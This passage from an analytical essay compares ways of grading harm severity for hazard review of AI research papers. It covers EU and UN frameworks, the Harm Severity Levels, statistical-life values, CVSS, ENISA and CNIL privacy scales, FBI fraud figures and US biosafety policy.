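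In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company should look for systemic risks. Under the EU's AI Act, such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model. The chapter then lists six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic:

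- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations";
- it "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions";
- it creates "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or permanent ones;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The fifth characteristic is close to the UN's irremediable character, and reach is related to breadth. Speed and chain reactions are useful additions. In the hospital attack, a reviewer who counted only the forty hospitals' patients would miss those in neighbouring towns, where diverted ambulances fill the emergency rooms. Speed matters for the reason behind Principle 24. If a harm arrives faster than anyone can respond, a remedy that exists in principle may come too late.

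These characteristics help a company identify risks but have no levels or weights. When the company later estimates severity, it can choose how to express the estimate. Samwald and colleagues give the examples of a word such as "critical" and a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore follow the code and still measure some harms entirely in money.

The code treats privacy risks less strictly than weapons risks. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include privacy, discrimination and sexual images made or shared without consent. But only four risks count as systemic from the start: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A company must analyse these four for every model the chapter covers, but it may conclude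 that a privacy harm is not systemic and analyse it no further.

Reviewers who borrowed from the code would have to drop the AI Act's condition about advanced models, because the method that exposed the dissidents might be simple statistics run on a laptop. The other characteristics transfer more easily, provided that "reach" means the number of people someone could use the method against, rather than the number of customers a model has.

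### A few victims can be enough

The case for this view is that rights belong to individuals, so a jailed dissident's claim is no weaker because only ten others have been jailed. Deaths and financial losses are also poor measures of many serious wrongs. If pupils use a published image model to make fake sexual pictures of a classmate, there may be only one victim and no financial loss. A threshold based on deaths or money would miss this harm, however low it was set.

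The UN test also excludes benefits to other people from the severity grade. Under the commentary to Principle 11, a company's good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights. The matching method might help historians identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet, but that does not make prison any less severe for the dissidents. Its benefits should be considered when deciding whether to publish. Similarly, a team using HUDERIA grades the harms first, then considers whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its use is compatible with human rights at all.

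The view sometimes weighs the harm to each victim against the number of victims, because breadth is one of the UN's criteria. In the Turing score, temporary harm scores at most 4 points and one death scores 4.5, so temporary harm cannot outrank a death, however many people it affects. But lasting damage to more than a million people scores 5 and outranks ten thousand deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether enough small harms can outweigh a great one, but the UN test depends only on the weaker claim that a grave wrong is still grave when it has few victims. I doubt a hazard review could do without that claim.

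The test also involves the people at risk in the grading. Under Principle 18, companies should consult the people they might harm or, where that is impossible, independent experts such as human-rights defenders. The people a paper might harm are usually unknown, so its reviewers would mostly depend on such experts. Someone who has helped dissidents after they were exposed knows things that a machine-learning researcher may not, such as whether the police also go after dissidents' families.

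### Three grades and one queue

Grading gravity, breadth and reversibility separately does not always show which of two papers is more severe. A paper that is worse on all three is clearly more severe. But the gas attack is graver than the exposure of the psychiatric records and reaches far fewer people, so an editor cannot tell from the grades which of those two papers is worse.

Defenders of the test can reply that reviewers seldom need a single rank. They have to decide what to do about each paper, and three grades are more useful for that than a total of 5 points, which would hide the differences between harms that call for different responses. A grave harm to a small, identifiable group is a reason to warn that group or to remove the data that would expose it. If a harm is broad but refundable, researchers could publish after giving banks a few months to prepare. The case for delay is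 strongest when the harm is irreversible.

Reviewers could also send a paper to full review if any one of its grades was very high. They would then consider the dissidents without having to compare them with the victims of the gas attack. But a great many papers would qualify, since an imaginative reviewer can connect almost any applied result to one death. To reduce the number, reviewers would have to consider how likely the harm is and how much the paper adds to public knowledge.

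Anyone grading reversibility would also need to establish who would provide the remedy. The UN expects a company that causes or contributes to a harm to help put it right. Three graduate students who release a voice-cloning method cannot repay 200,000 pensioners defrauded with it, and would not know who they were. The fraud is reversible only if banks refund the money, so its grade should be worse in countries where banks usually refuse.

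The reply is weakest when time is short. A conference that can send only twenty papers to specialists may have to choose between the toxin model and the matching method for the last place. It needs either a formula that weighs gravity against breadth at a set rate, as the Turing score does, or a panel that decides and records its reasons. The Council of Europe leaves that choice to whoever carries out the assessment.

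## The view that all harms fit on one scale

People who favour a common scale want one set of levels for weapons, cyber, fraud and privacy, so that any two harms at level 3 are about equally bad. With such a scale, a conference that had two dangerous papers and only one specialist left to review them could more easily decide which paper the specialist should take. To build the scale, someone has to decide how much stolen money, or how many lost jobs, would be as bad as one death.

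### The Harm Severity Levels

A detailed scale of this kind comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapted a method from nuclear power and spaceflight, in which engineers trace the steps from a fault to an accident, then estimate how likely the accident is and how much damage it would do. Their version is for people assessing a whole AI system, and it grades damage on six Harm Severity Levels. Each figure below is the minimum for its level, as printed:

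| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Riots and violence in several cities |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Widespread rioting, or martial law |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Several states severely destabilised |
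| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | Order breaks down in dozens of countries |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | Civilisation collapses in many places |

The full table also covers the wider economy, the environment and relations between countries, with familiar events as a guide to the levels. A bad multi-car crash is level 1, the attacks of 11 September 2001 are level 3 and the Second World War is level 5.

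Wisakanto and colleagues took the death figures from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. The upper end of level 1 is the eighth number, 21. For each later level they multiplied by the next number in the sequence:

- level 2 ends at 21 × 34 = 714;
- level 3 ends at 714 × 55 = 39,270;
- level 4 ends at 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030;
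- level 5 ends at 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320.

The upper limits of levels 1 to 5 are about 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million, and each level starts where the previous one ends. The next limit would be 117 billion, about fourteen times the number of people alive, so level 6 needs no upper limit.

The levels widen quickly. Level 2 runs from 20 deaths to 35 times as many, and level 5 from 3.5 million to more than 140 times as many. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this growth to reflect how damage from AI can cascade through society, and they picked the starting number to give limits of a practical size. The starting number can change the grade a reviewer gives. If they had started one place earlier in the sequence, at 13, level 3 would begin at 273 deaths instead of 700, and the gas attack in the railway station, with three hundred dead, would move from "tragic" to "severe".

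### Converting deaths into other harms

Each amount in the other columns is supposed to be as harmful as the deaths in the same row. The money column works out to $10 million per death at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, but only $1 million at level 4, where the table lists $40 billion beside 40,000 deaths.

The $40 billion threshold for level 4 is almost certainly a misprint for $400 billion. As printed, the dollar threshold rises less than sixfold from level 3 to level 4 and then 875-fold to level 5. With $400 billion, the steps would be about 57-fold and 88-fold, close to the 55-fold and 89-fold steps in the death column. The table also lists Hurricane Katrina as a level 3 event, but Katrina did roughly $125 billion of damage, which would put it on level 4 if that level began at $40 billion.

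At level 6 the rate falls to $800,000 a death, probably deliberately. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion, several times the value of everything people own.

The job figures have a clearer error. On the first four levels, the scale equates one death with about 300 people out of work for at least a year. Level 5 lists 15,000 unemployed, which is fewer than level 3, but the same ratio would give about a billion. A reviewer who took the printed number literally would have to give mass redundancies at one large company the same grade as the Second World War.

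Together the two rates also give unemployment a dollar value. If 300 lost jobs and $10 million are each as bad as one death, a year without work is as bad as losing about $33,000. Someone who never works again counts the same as someone out of work for a year, because the column has no entry for longer spells. Social disruption has no rate. Wisakanto and colleagues placed riots in several cities level with twenty deaths because they judged the two to be equally bad, and a reader cannot check that judgement with arithmetic.

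On this scale, the gas attack is level 2. The hospital attack, with two deaths, and the phone fraud, at €80 million, are both level 1. The exposure of two million psychiatric records is harder to place because the table has no column for privacy. If 5,000 patients lost their jobs for a year, that alone would make it level 1. A reviewer could also convert the exposure itself into money, since the damage column covers anything with a dollar equivalent. At $100 a patient, the total would be $200 million, which is level 2, but at $3,500 a patient it would be $7 billion, which is level 3 and above the gas attack. The table has no guidance on which figure is right, so the ranking would depend on the value the reviewer chose.

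### Combining severity with likelihood

The assessor next estimates how likely the harm is within a set period, such as one year or five. Most of the nine likelihood levels cover a tenfold range. The highest covers anything with a chance of at least 1 in 10, and the lowest is for events that are close to impossible. No level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Each pair of severity and likelihood levels corresponds to a risk level from 0 to 9.

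The risk levels come close to a ranking by expected deaths. Multiplying the smallest number of deaths in each severity level by the smallest probability in each likelihood level gives these ranges:

| Risk level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 to 4 |
| 6 | 5 to 350 |
| 7 | 70 to 5,000 |
| 8 | 4,000 to 500,000 |
| 9 | 350,000 or more |

The ranges overlap a little. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths gets a 7, while a 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths gets an 8, although the first has the higher expected toll. Still, the Harm Severity Levels have an advantage over most severity scales because they express severity as a rough quantity, which a reviewer needs to calculate the expected harm that a paper adds.

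The severity table needs little change to apply to a paper, because it describes outcomes rather than AI systems. The likelihood estimate needs more change, because a reviewer would have to compare the likelihood with and without publication, and tenfold ranges are too coarse for that. A paper that tripled the chance of an attack from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 3,000 would leave both the likelihood level and the risk level unchanged.

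Reviewers might also want a different rule for disagreements. When team members' estimates differ widely, Wisakanto and colleagues ask them to compare their reasons and revise, then use the highest remaining estimate. This protects a company against missing a danger. At a conference, where papers compete for a few specialists' time, it would favour whichever paper had the most alarmed reviewer.

The method is still at an early stage. The PRA for AI website, where the team offers its spreadsheet, lists a test version from November 2024 as the current release. An error in one cell of the severity table is easy to correct, but reviewers should do so before they rely on the grades.

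### Earlier scales in words

Before anyone attached numbers to the levels, AI risk assessors borrowed a scale from information security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published it in 2012 to help organisations judge threats to their computer systems. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, adapted it for AI in work they first circulated in 2022. It has five levels:

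- *Very low:* a negligible effect.
- *Low:* a limited effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people.
- *Moderate:* a serious effect, which may include significant harm to people but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
- *High:* a severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss, loss of life, or an organisation's inability to do one of its main jobs.
- *Very high:* several severe or catastrophic effects.

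Barrett and colleagues kept nearly all of NIST's wording. They widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" at every level and added a list of things that could lead to catastrophe, including failures that hit many essential services at once, bias against a large part of a population, and small harms that build up. The list is useful to a reviewer, but it describes how a disaster might happen more than how bad it would be.

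The scale rates all harms, including deaths, financial losses and disrupted services, with the same five words, but it doesn't specify how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. Its top levels also barely distinguish between disasters. One death is enough for "high", and a hospital attack that killed two patients could count as several catastrophic effects and so get the same "very high" as a pandemic. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the lower levels were unevenly spaced and suggested that NIST replace the words "serious" and "significant" so that "moderate" would be closer to the middle. They also allowed organisations to use numerical estimates and thresholds instead, but didn't propose any.

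Governments still often use scales that describe severity in words. The *Risk consequence guidance table* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has five levels, from insignificant to severe, for several kinds of AI risk. But harms rated with the same level names are not necessarily on the same scale. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* rates incidents for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and its developers "do not assert equivalence" between levels in different categories.

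### Ranking harms without pricing them

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to compare harms using only their order of severity. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse. An ordinal scale requires them to agree only on the order. The method is meant to help policymakers and organisations decide which kinds of AI harm to deal with first.

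The team worked from 816 expert annotations of real incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation recorded a category of harm, such as physical or financial, and the group it affected. The team then ranked nine groups by how serious harm to each is. As an illustration, they put artists and content creators at 1, workers at 5, users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9.

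To score a category, Vei and colleagues plot what share of its harms falls on each group and measure the area under the resulting curve, in a variation on the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. The calculation simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ number of groups

If half the harms in a category fell on workers and half on vulnerable groups, the average rank would be 6 and the score 5.5 ÷ 9, or 0.61. In the real data, political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, human-rights harm 0.67 and financial harm 0.51.

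These scores avoid putting a price on a life, but two problems remain. Averaging ranks treats every step between neighbouring groups as equal, which is close to the assumption that Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. The scores also depend on who suffers, not on what happens to them. A user who dies counts for 6, while a member of the public who sees a misleading advert counts for 9. If care home residents counted as a vulnerable group, a gas attack on them would rank below an identical attack on passengers in a station.

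The team tested how much the results depended on its ranking of the groups. Making up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups hardly changed the order of the categories (correlations were at least 0.97). However, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 between the most and least favourable rankings. Small disagreements about whose harm matters most therefore have little effect on the results, but large ones can change them substantially.

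A reviewer of papers would have trouble using a single scale of harm. A new result has not yet led to any incidents, so the reviewer would have to imagine the victims. The reviewer could then use the scores to decide which papers to read first, but multiplying them by a probability would give a number with no clear meaning.

### Statistical lives and health-years

Governments and health researchers measured different harms in common units long before AI. US regulators use the *value of a statistical life* to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It represents what a person would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026). Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from a faulty heater, and each would pay $142 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million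 to prevent one expected death.

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Both figures come from a table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and the department updates the table for prices and incomes.

The value of a statistical life measures the trade-offs people make between money and small, everyday risks. It is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, and it may be a poor guide to a disaster in which hospitals fail and whole towns lose their livelihoods. It also depends on how much money people have, so a reviewer grading harm across the world would have to either apply an American figure everywhere or use local figures and give deaths in poor countries less weight.

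Even within one country, regulators have disagreed about whether to assign every life the same value. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results using a value of about $26 million for a child's life, twice the value for an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. Its reasons included that the value assigned to a person's life would halve abruptly at age 18, and that there were few studies, some of them surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando.

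Health researchers often use the *disability-adjusted life year* instead, which is one lost year of healthy life. They multiply the years people spend ill or injured by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for death, then add the years people lose by dying early. If the three hundred people in the station each lost forty years, their deaths would account for 12,000 disability-adjusted life years. A thousand injured people living for two years with a weight of 0.3 would add 600.

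Health-years can also measure part of the harm in the privacy case. If one in a hundred of the two million patients became depressed for six months, with a weight of 0.4, they would lose 4,000 health-years in total, about a third of the loss from the gas attack. But this total includes only the illness that the exposure caused. A patient who lost a job but stayed healthy would add nothing to it, nor would a dissident jailed by a government for an anonymous post, if prison did not harm their health. The total would also leave out any stolen money.

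Health-years, unlike the single value of a statistical life, also count a death at twenty for more than a death at eighty. Some people think this is obviously right, and others consider it discrimination against the old. The Harm Severity Levels count every death the same, as the regulators do.

### The implied price of a life

Any threshold that pairs a sum of money with a number of deaths implies a price per life, which is the money divided by the deaths. California's SB 53 pairs $1 billion with 50 people killed or seriously injured, which implies $20 million. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses minimums of $200 billion and 2,000 casualties, which imply $100 million. The top level of a rubric from a 2026 Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, implies only $100,000.

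| Source of the figures | Implied price of a life | Share of the US government value | Deaths that equal a loss of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | about $100 million | 7 times | 10 |
| SB 53 | $20 million | 1.4 times | 50 |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 1 | 70 |
| Harm Severity Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | $10 million | 0.7 | 100 |
| Harm Severity Level 4, as printed | $1 million | 0.07 | 1,000 |
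| Harm Severity Level 6 | $800,000 | 0.06 | 1,250 |
| Delphi rubric, top level | $100,000 | 0.007 | 10,000 |

A higher price per death gives deaths more weight relative to money. Under OpenAI's figures, a theft of $1 billion is as serious as ten casualties, and under the top level of the Delphi rubric it is as serious as ten thousand deaths. Two reviewers, each using a different one of these scales, could agree on every fact about a fraud paper and a weapons paper and still disagree about which is more serious.

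OpenAI's price is very approximate. Depending on how "hundreds of billions" and "thousands" are read, it could range from about $22 million per casualty ($200 billion and 9,000 casualties) to $450 million ($900 billion and 2,000 casualties). OpenAI and SB 53 also both count grave or serious injuries together with deaths, so dividing dollars by casualties gives an injury the same price as a death, whereas US regulators normally value an injury at a fraction of a death.

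A fair objection to the whole calculation is that OpenAI and the California legislature never announced a price. Their figures are alternative triggers, and either one is enough. They may have decided separately how many casualties and how much damage would make a disaster. Similarly, an engineer can set a fire alarm to go off at a certain temperature or a certain density of smoke without working out how much smoke is equivalent to a degree of heat.

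The objection refutes the view that California values a life at $20 million, but it does less to defend the thresholds as a way of setting priorities. SB 53 could cover a theft of $1.1 billion but not an attack that killed 45 people. Separate triggers also miss mixed harms, such as an attack that killed 45 people and did $900 million of damage, which would narrowly miss both. With a stated price per life, a reviewer could add the deaths to the damage. At $20 million a life, the total would be $1.8 billion, far above the $1 billion threshold.

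Wisakanto and colleagues cannot use the same defence, because they set out to make the harms on each level equal. They could instead point out that the levels are wide. Level 2 covers 20 to 700 deaths and $200 million to $7 billion, so a pair of harms on that level could imply any value from under $300,000 to $350 million per life. Such wide levels avoid false precision, but they also give the gas attack the same grade as a $200 million theft, which many people would reject.

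### Why the comparison should be visible

The best argument for a common scale is that reviewers compare harms whether or not they have one. Suppose a panel has two otherwise similar papers, one that could lead to five deaths and one that could cause $30 million in losses, and sends the first to a specialist sooner. It has valued a life at more than $6 million, even if it never thought about money. If it then puts a $100 million fraud ahead of the same five deaths, it has valued a life at less than $20 million. A single choice reveals very little, but after a few hundred, an outsider could either work out a narrow range for that value or find that the panel contradicts itself.

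Contradictory judgments of severity waste specialists' time. If the fraud reviewers spend a day preventing a $1 million loss while the weapons reviewers don't get to a day's work that would save a life, moving a specialist from fraud to weapons would do more good, provided a life is valued at more than $1 million. Nobody can see this while each group judges severity by its own private standard.

A published rate also gives critics something to correct. The Consumer Product Safety Commission put its doubled value for children in writing, so economists could examine the surveys behind it and point out the drop at age eighteen, and the commission withdrew it. If its staff had quietly favoured rules that protect children, nobody could have tested their reasons in the same way. The mistakes in the Harm Severity Levels are a smaller example. Any reader who checks the arithmetic can find the missing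 zero at level 4, whereas a panel that undervalued deaths by the same factor in private discussion might never notice.

Critics can accept all this and still doubt that one number should settle the matter. A panel could be just as open by recording its reasons for each paper in words. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single score for a whole AI system hides how its risks differ, so they also report results for each of six areas, including public health, infrastructure and the economy. A precise rate can also make a guess look like a measurement, especially for harms such as lost privacy that have no agreed price.

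Reviewers can partly address this by checking whether different prices per life change the order of the papers. The phone fraud takes about $90 million, so the gas attack outranks it at any price above $300,000 a life, even if the injured are not counted. Every price in the table except the one from the Delphi rubric is above that threshold, and most panels could stop testing there. Ranking the exposure of the psychiatric records also requires a price for having a diagnosis revealed. At $10 million a life, the gas attack equals a loss of $3 billion, and the exposure is worse if having a diagnosis revealed is as bad, on average, as losing more than $1,500.

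## The view that each kind of harm needs its own scale

People who favour separate scales would compare each harm only with others of its kind. A privacy expert would grade the paper on matching psychiatric records against other privacy harms, and a security expert would grade the hospital paper against other cyberattacks. Nobody would convert one grade into the other or put a dollar value on an exposed diagnosis. A hazard review could borrow its scales from security engineers, privacy regulators, fraud investigators and biologists, who had ways of grading harm long before AI researchers needed one.

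### Cyber

Security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, an American non-profit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies version 4.0, which gives every flaw a score from 0 to 10. The assessor records how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attack requires, and how badly it damages the secrecy, accuracy and availability of what is on the system.

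A flaw that let anyone on the internet take over a hospital's record system, without a password or a mistake by the staff, would score 9.3 on CVSS. If the attacker first needed an administrator's login, the score would fall to 8.6, although a successful attack would hurt patients just as much. CVSS therefore combines severity with something close to likelihood, whereas a hazard review rates them separately. The score also doesn't depend on how many computers run the software, so a flaw in a program that three laboratories use can score as high as one in a program on a billion phones.

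Version 4.0 has two optional metrics that seem to fill these gaps, but neither changes the score. The security company Rapid7 (2023) summarised them. *Recovery* describes how a system gets back to work after an attack: automatically, with a user's help, or not at all. *Value Density* describes how much an attacker gains from exploiting the flaw once, and is either diffuse or concentrated.

They also don't measure what a reviewer needs. Recovery concerns the computer, so a reviewer would choose "user" for the hospital attack, where technicians restore nearly all the files, even though two patients have died. A value of "diffuse" means that each break-in yields little, as when an attacker takes over one person's email program instead of a company's mail server, but a criminal could still break into a million email programs. Another optional metric, *Safety*, does concern people, but it has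 a single value for everything from one major injury to many deaths.

CVSS grades a flaw that someone has already found. The hospital paper comes with code for finding flaws, so a reviewer could score the flaws found in the paper's tests, but the next user will run the code on other software. A reviewer would also need to note separately whether a fix exists, because CVSS 4.0 retired the metric for that, Remediation Level, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

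Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, grades whole events. Its analysts add up the cost of lost business, emergency response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, then estimate how many people the event affected. They use both figures to place the event in one of five categories, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explained.

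In August 2025 hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for weeks. The attack also harmed more than 5,000 other organisations (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). It put the attack in Category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion (NFDA, *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact*, 2025), so any figure in the modelled range would have led to the same category.

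The centre's method covers breadth better than CVSS does, but it accounts for reversibility only through financial cost. A factory that spends £50 million restoring its systems adds the same amount to the total as one that permanently loses designs worth £50 million. The two deaths in the hospital attack would not raise the total. The method would also be harder for a reviewer to apply, because the centre's analysts can study an attack after it happens, while a reviewer would have to forecast its cost beforehand.

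*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early scale that OpenAI used to assess Codex, a model that wrote short programs. OpenAI graded each hazard by severity and probability. The four severity categories distinguish harms partly by breadth and reversibility. An error with serious consequences is "critical" if it affects many people and "major" if it affects a few. Significant damage to the environment is "catastrophic" if it is irreversible and "critical" if it is not.

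The framework is now mostly of historical interest. Khlaaf and colleagues thought Codex was unlikely to help anyone build a weapons system, because it could write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks. Their severity categories are less dated, with one exception. They rate "direct harm" as catastrophic but define it to include emotional injury and damage to property, so a reviewer who followed the wording would grade an abusive message the same as a death.

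They also expected that limiting how fast and how much customers could use Codex would lower the weapons hazard from catastrophic to major. Such limits are not an option for a published method.

### Privacy

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed a formula for data breaches with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities. Organisations could use it to decide whether to tell a regulator, and the people concerned, that their data had leaked. In ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), severity depends on the kind of data, how easily someone could identify the people in it, and what happened to it:

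severity = context × ease of identification + circumstances

Context scores run from 1 to 4. Contact details usually score 1, habits and locations 2, financial data 3, and health or political opinions 4, but the assessor can adjust these scores. For example, a list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a restaurant and 4 if the people on it work undercover for the police. Ease of identification scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Lost secrecy, lost accuracy, lost availability and malicious intent can each add as much as half a point for circumstances.

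Suppose a data broker buys the anonymized psychiatric records and sells them to unknown buyers. Health data score 4, identification is extremely difficult (0.25), and the circumstances add 0.5 for the unknown buyers and 0.5 for the broker's intent. The severity is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, the bottom of "medium". With the published matching method, the broker can name every patient, so ease of identification rises to 1 and severity to 4 × 1 + 1 = 5, which is "very high" (4 or above). The formula suits this kind of paper well because it includes ease of identification, which the method changes.

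Breadth does not affect the score. The assessor flags a breach that involves more than 100 people, but the score is 5 whether the broker names 101 patients or two million. Reversibility has little effect. Permanently losing access to data adds a quarter of a point more than losing it temporarily, and the scale has no such distinction for lost secrecy. When the gang locks the hospital records without copying them, the score is 4 × 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 4.75. That is only a quarter of a point less than the score for the psychiatric records, although the hospitals recover their files within four days and the diagnoses can never be secret again.

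Van Eecke, who presented the formula as the starting point for a tool by the law firm DLA Piper, argued that such a method keeps gut feeling out of the assessment. ENISA was more cautious, warning that the scores were only for use inside the formula, not for ranking types of data in general. It also let organisations argue in writing for a different level.

France's data protection regulator has no formula. CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018), a guide for organisations that have to assess the privacy risks of handling personal data, has four levels, which depend on whether people can overcome the consequences:

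| Level | Can people overcome the consequences? | Some of CNIL's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Yes, without any problem | Spam, time lost repeating a form |
| 2. Limited | Yes, despite a few difficulties | A missed promotion, unexpected bank charges |
| 3. Significant | Yes, but with real and serious difficulties | A lost job, stolen money that nobody refunds, depression |
| 4. Maximum | Perhaps not | Substantial debts, inability to work, death |

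Reversibility accounts for most of the grade here, and it measures how well a person's life recovers rather than whether the data can be made private again. If an employer learns of a patient's diagnosis and the patient finds another job after a hard year, the harm is graded level 3, even though the diagnosis will never be secret again. That seems closer to what people mean by recovering from a harm than restoring a file does.

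CNIL lets assessors raise or lower a severity level for several reasons, including how many recipients get the data, but not for the number of victims. A reviewer would also have to decide whose consequences to grade. Most of the two million patients would be at level 1, while the 5,000 who lose their jobs would be at level 3. CNIL advises choosing the level that best matches the potential impacts, but that does not settle whether to grade the typical patient or the worst-off. CNIL's severity level also takes account of an organisation's own safeguards. Researchers have no such safeguards to offer a paper's victims, so a reviewer should count only the protection those people already have.

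### Fraud

Fraud investigators usually report money lost and the number of complaints, without turning them into levels. The latest annual US figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 people filed 452,868 complaints about online fraud and reported losing $17.7 billion, or about $39,000 per complaint.

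Complaint counts and financial losses can rank the same crimes differently. Extortion led to 89,129 complaints and $122 million in losses, while investment fraud led to fewer complaints, 72,984, but $8.6 billion in losses. A reviewer who ranked papers by number of victims would put a tool for extortion above one for investment fraud, but ranking them by money lost would reverse the order.

Some of the worst harm in these crimes is not financial. In sextortion, criminals threaten to publish sexual images of someone, often after tricking the victim into sending them. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 complaints about it and lost a total of $1.3 million, or about $115 each, which is almost useless as a measure of what they went through. The FBI also referred 38 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud to a specialist for suicide intervention.

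Totals also depend on which losses investigators include. The FBI recorded $32 million of losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, across more than 3,600 complaints. The FBI noted that this figure normally omits lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with repairs, and that some victims report no loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre includes lost business and repairs, and its estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack alone is nearly eighty times as large. If a reviewer put these two figures on the same scale, the gap between them would mostly reflect differences in which losses each organization counts.

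Fraud figures offer a direct measure of reversibility because investigators can see how much money banks stop. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team took on 3,900 cases in which thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, the share was about half. But these cases were all reported early enough to try a freeze, and the frozen money equals only about 4% of all reported losses from online fraud. The 58% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much money banks could refund from the voice-cloning fraud.

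The statistics are more useful for checking whether a reviewer's scenario is realistic. In 2025, people filed 22,364 complaints involving AI with the FBI, with losses of $893 million. The voice-cloning fraud takes about a tenth as much money, but from nearly nine times as many people. Not every victim files a complaint, so the true number of victims is surely higher, but a reviewer would still have to explain why a single paper would enable fraud against so many.

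### Weapons

US policy on dangerous biological research sets out which work needs review more than it grades possible harms. A 2024 policy put dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential under one review process. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the president ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

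The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance on it. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy starts from the possible consequences of the research.

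The US government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
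- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reviving an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

Work that only might lead to one of these outcomes can get federal money after an independent review. Greater harmfulness is a matter of severity, while transmissibility and host range largely determine breadth. Resistance to vaccines and drugs makes the harm harder to remedy, because doctors could do less for the people infected. But the policy does not divide any of the outcomes into levels. A virus that spreads slightly better and one that spreads ten times better both count as "more transmissible", and a reviewer would have to distinguish them by judging the consequences for society. The policy also allows medical benefits to be weighed against those consequences, so its result does not reflect severity alone.

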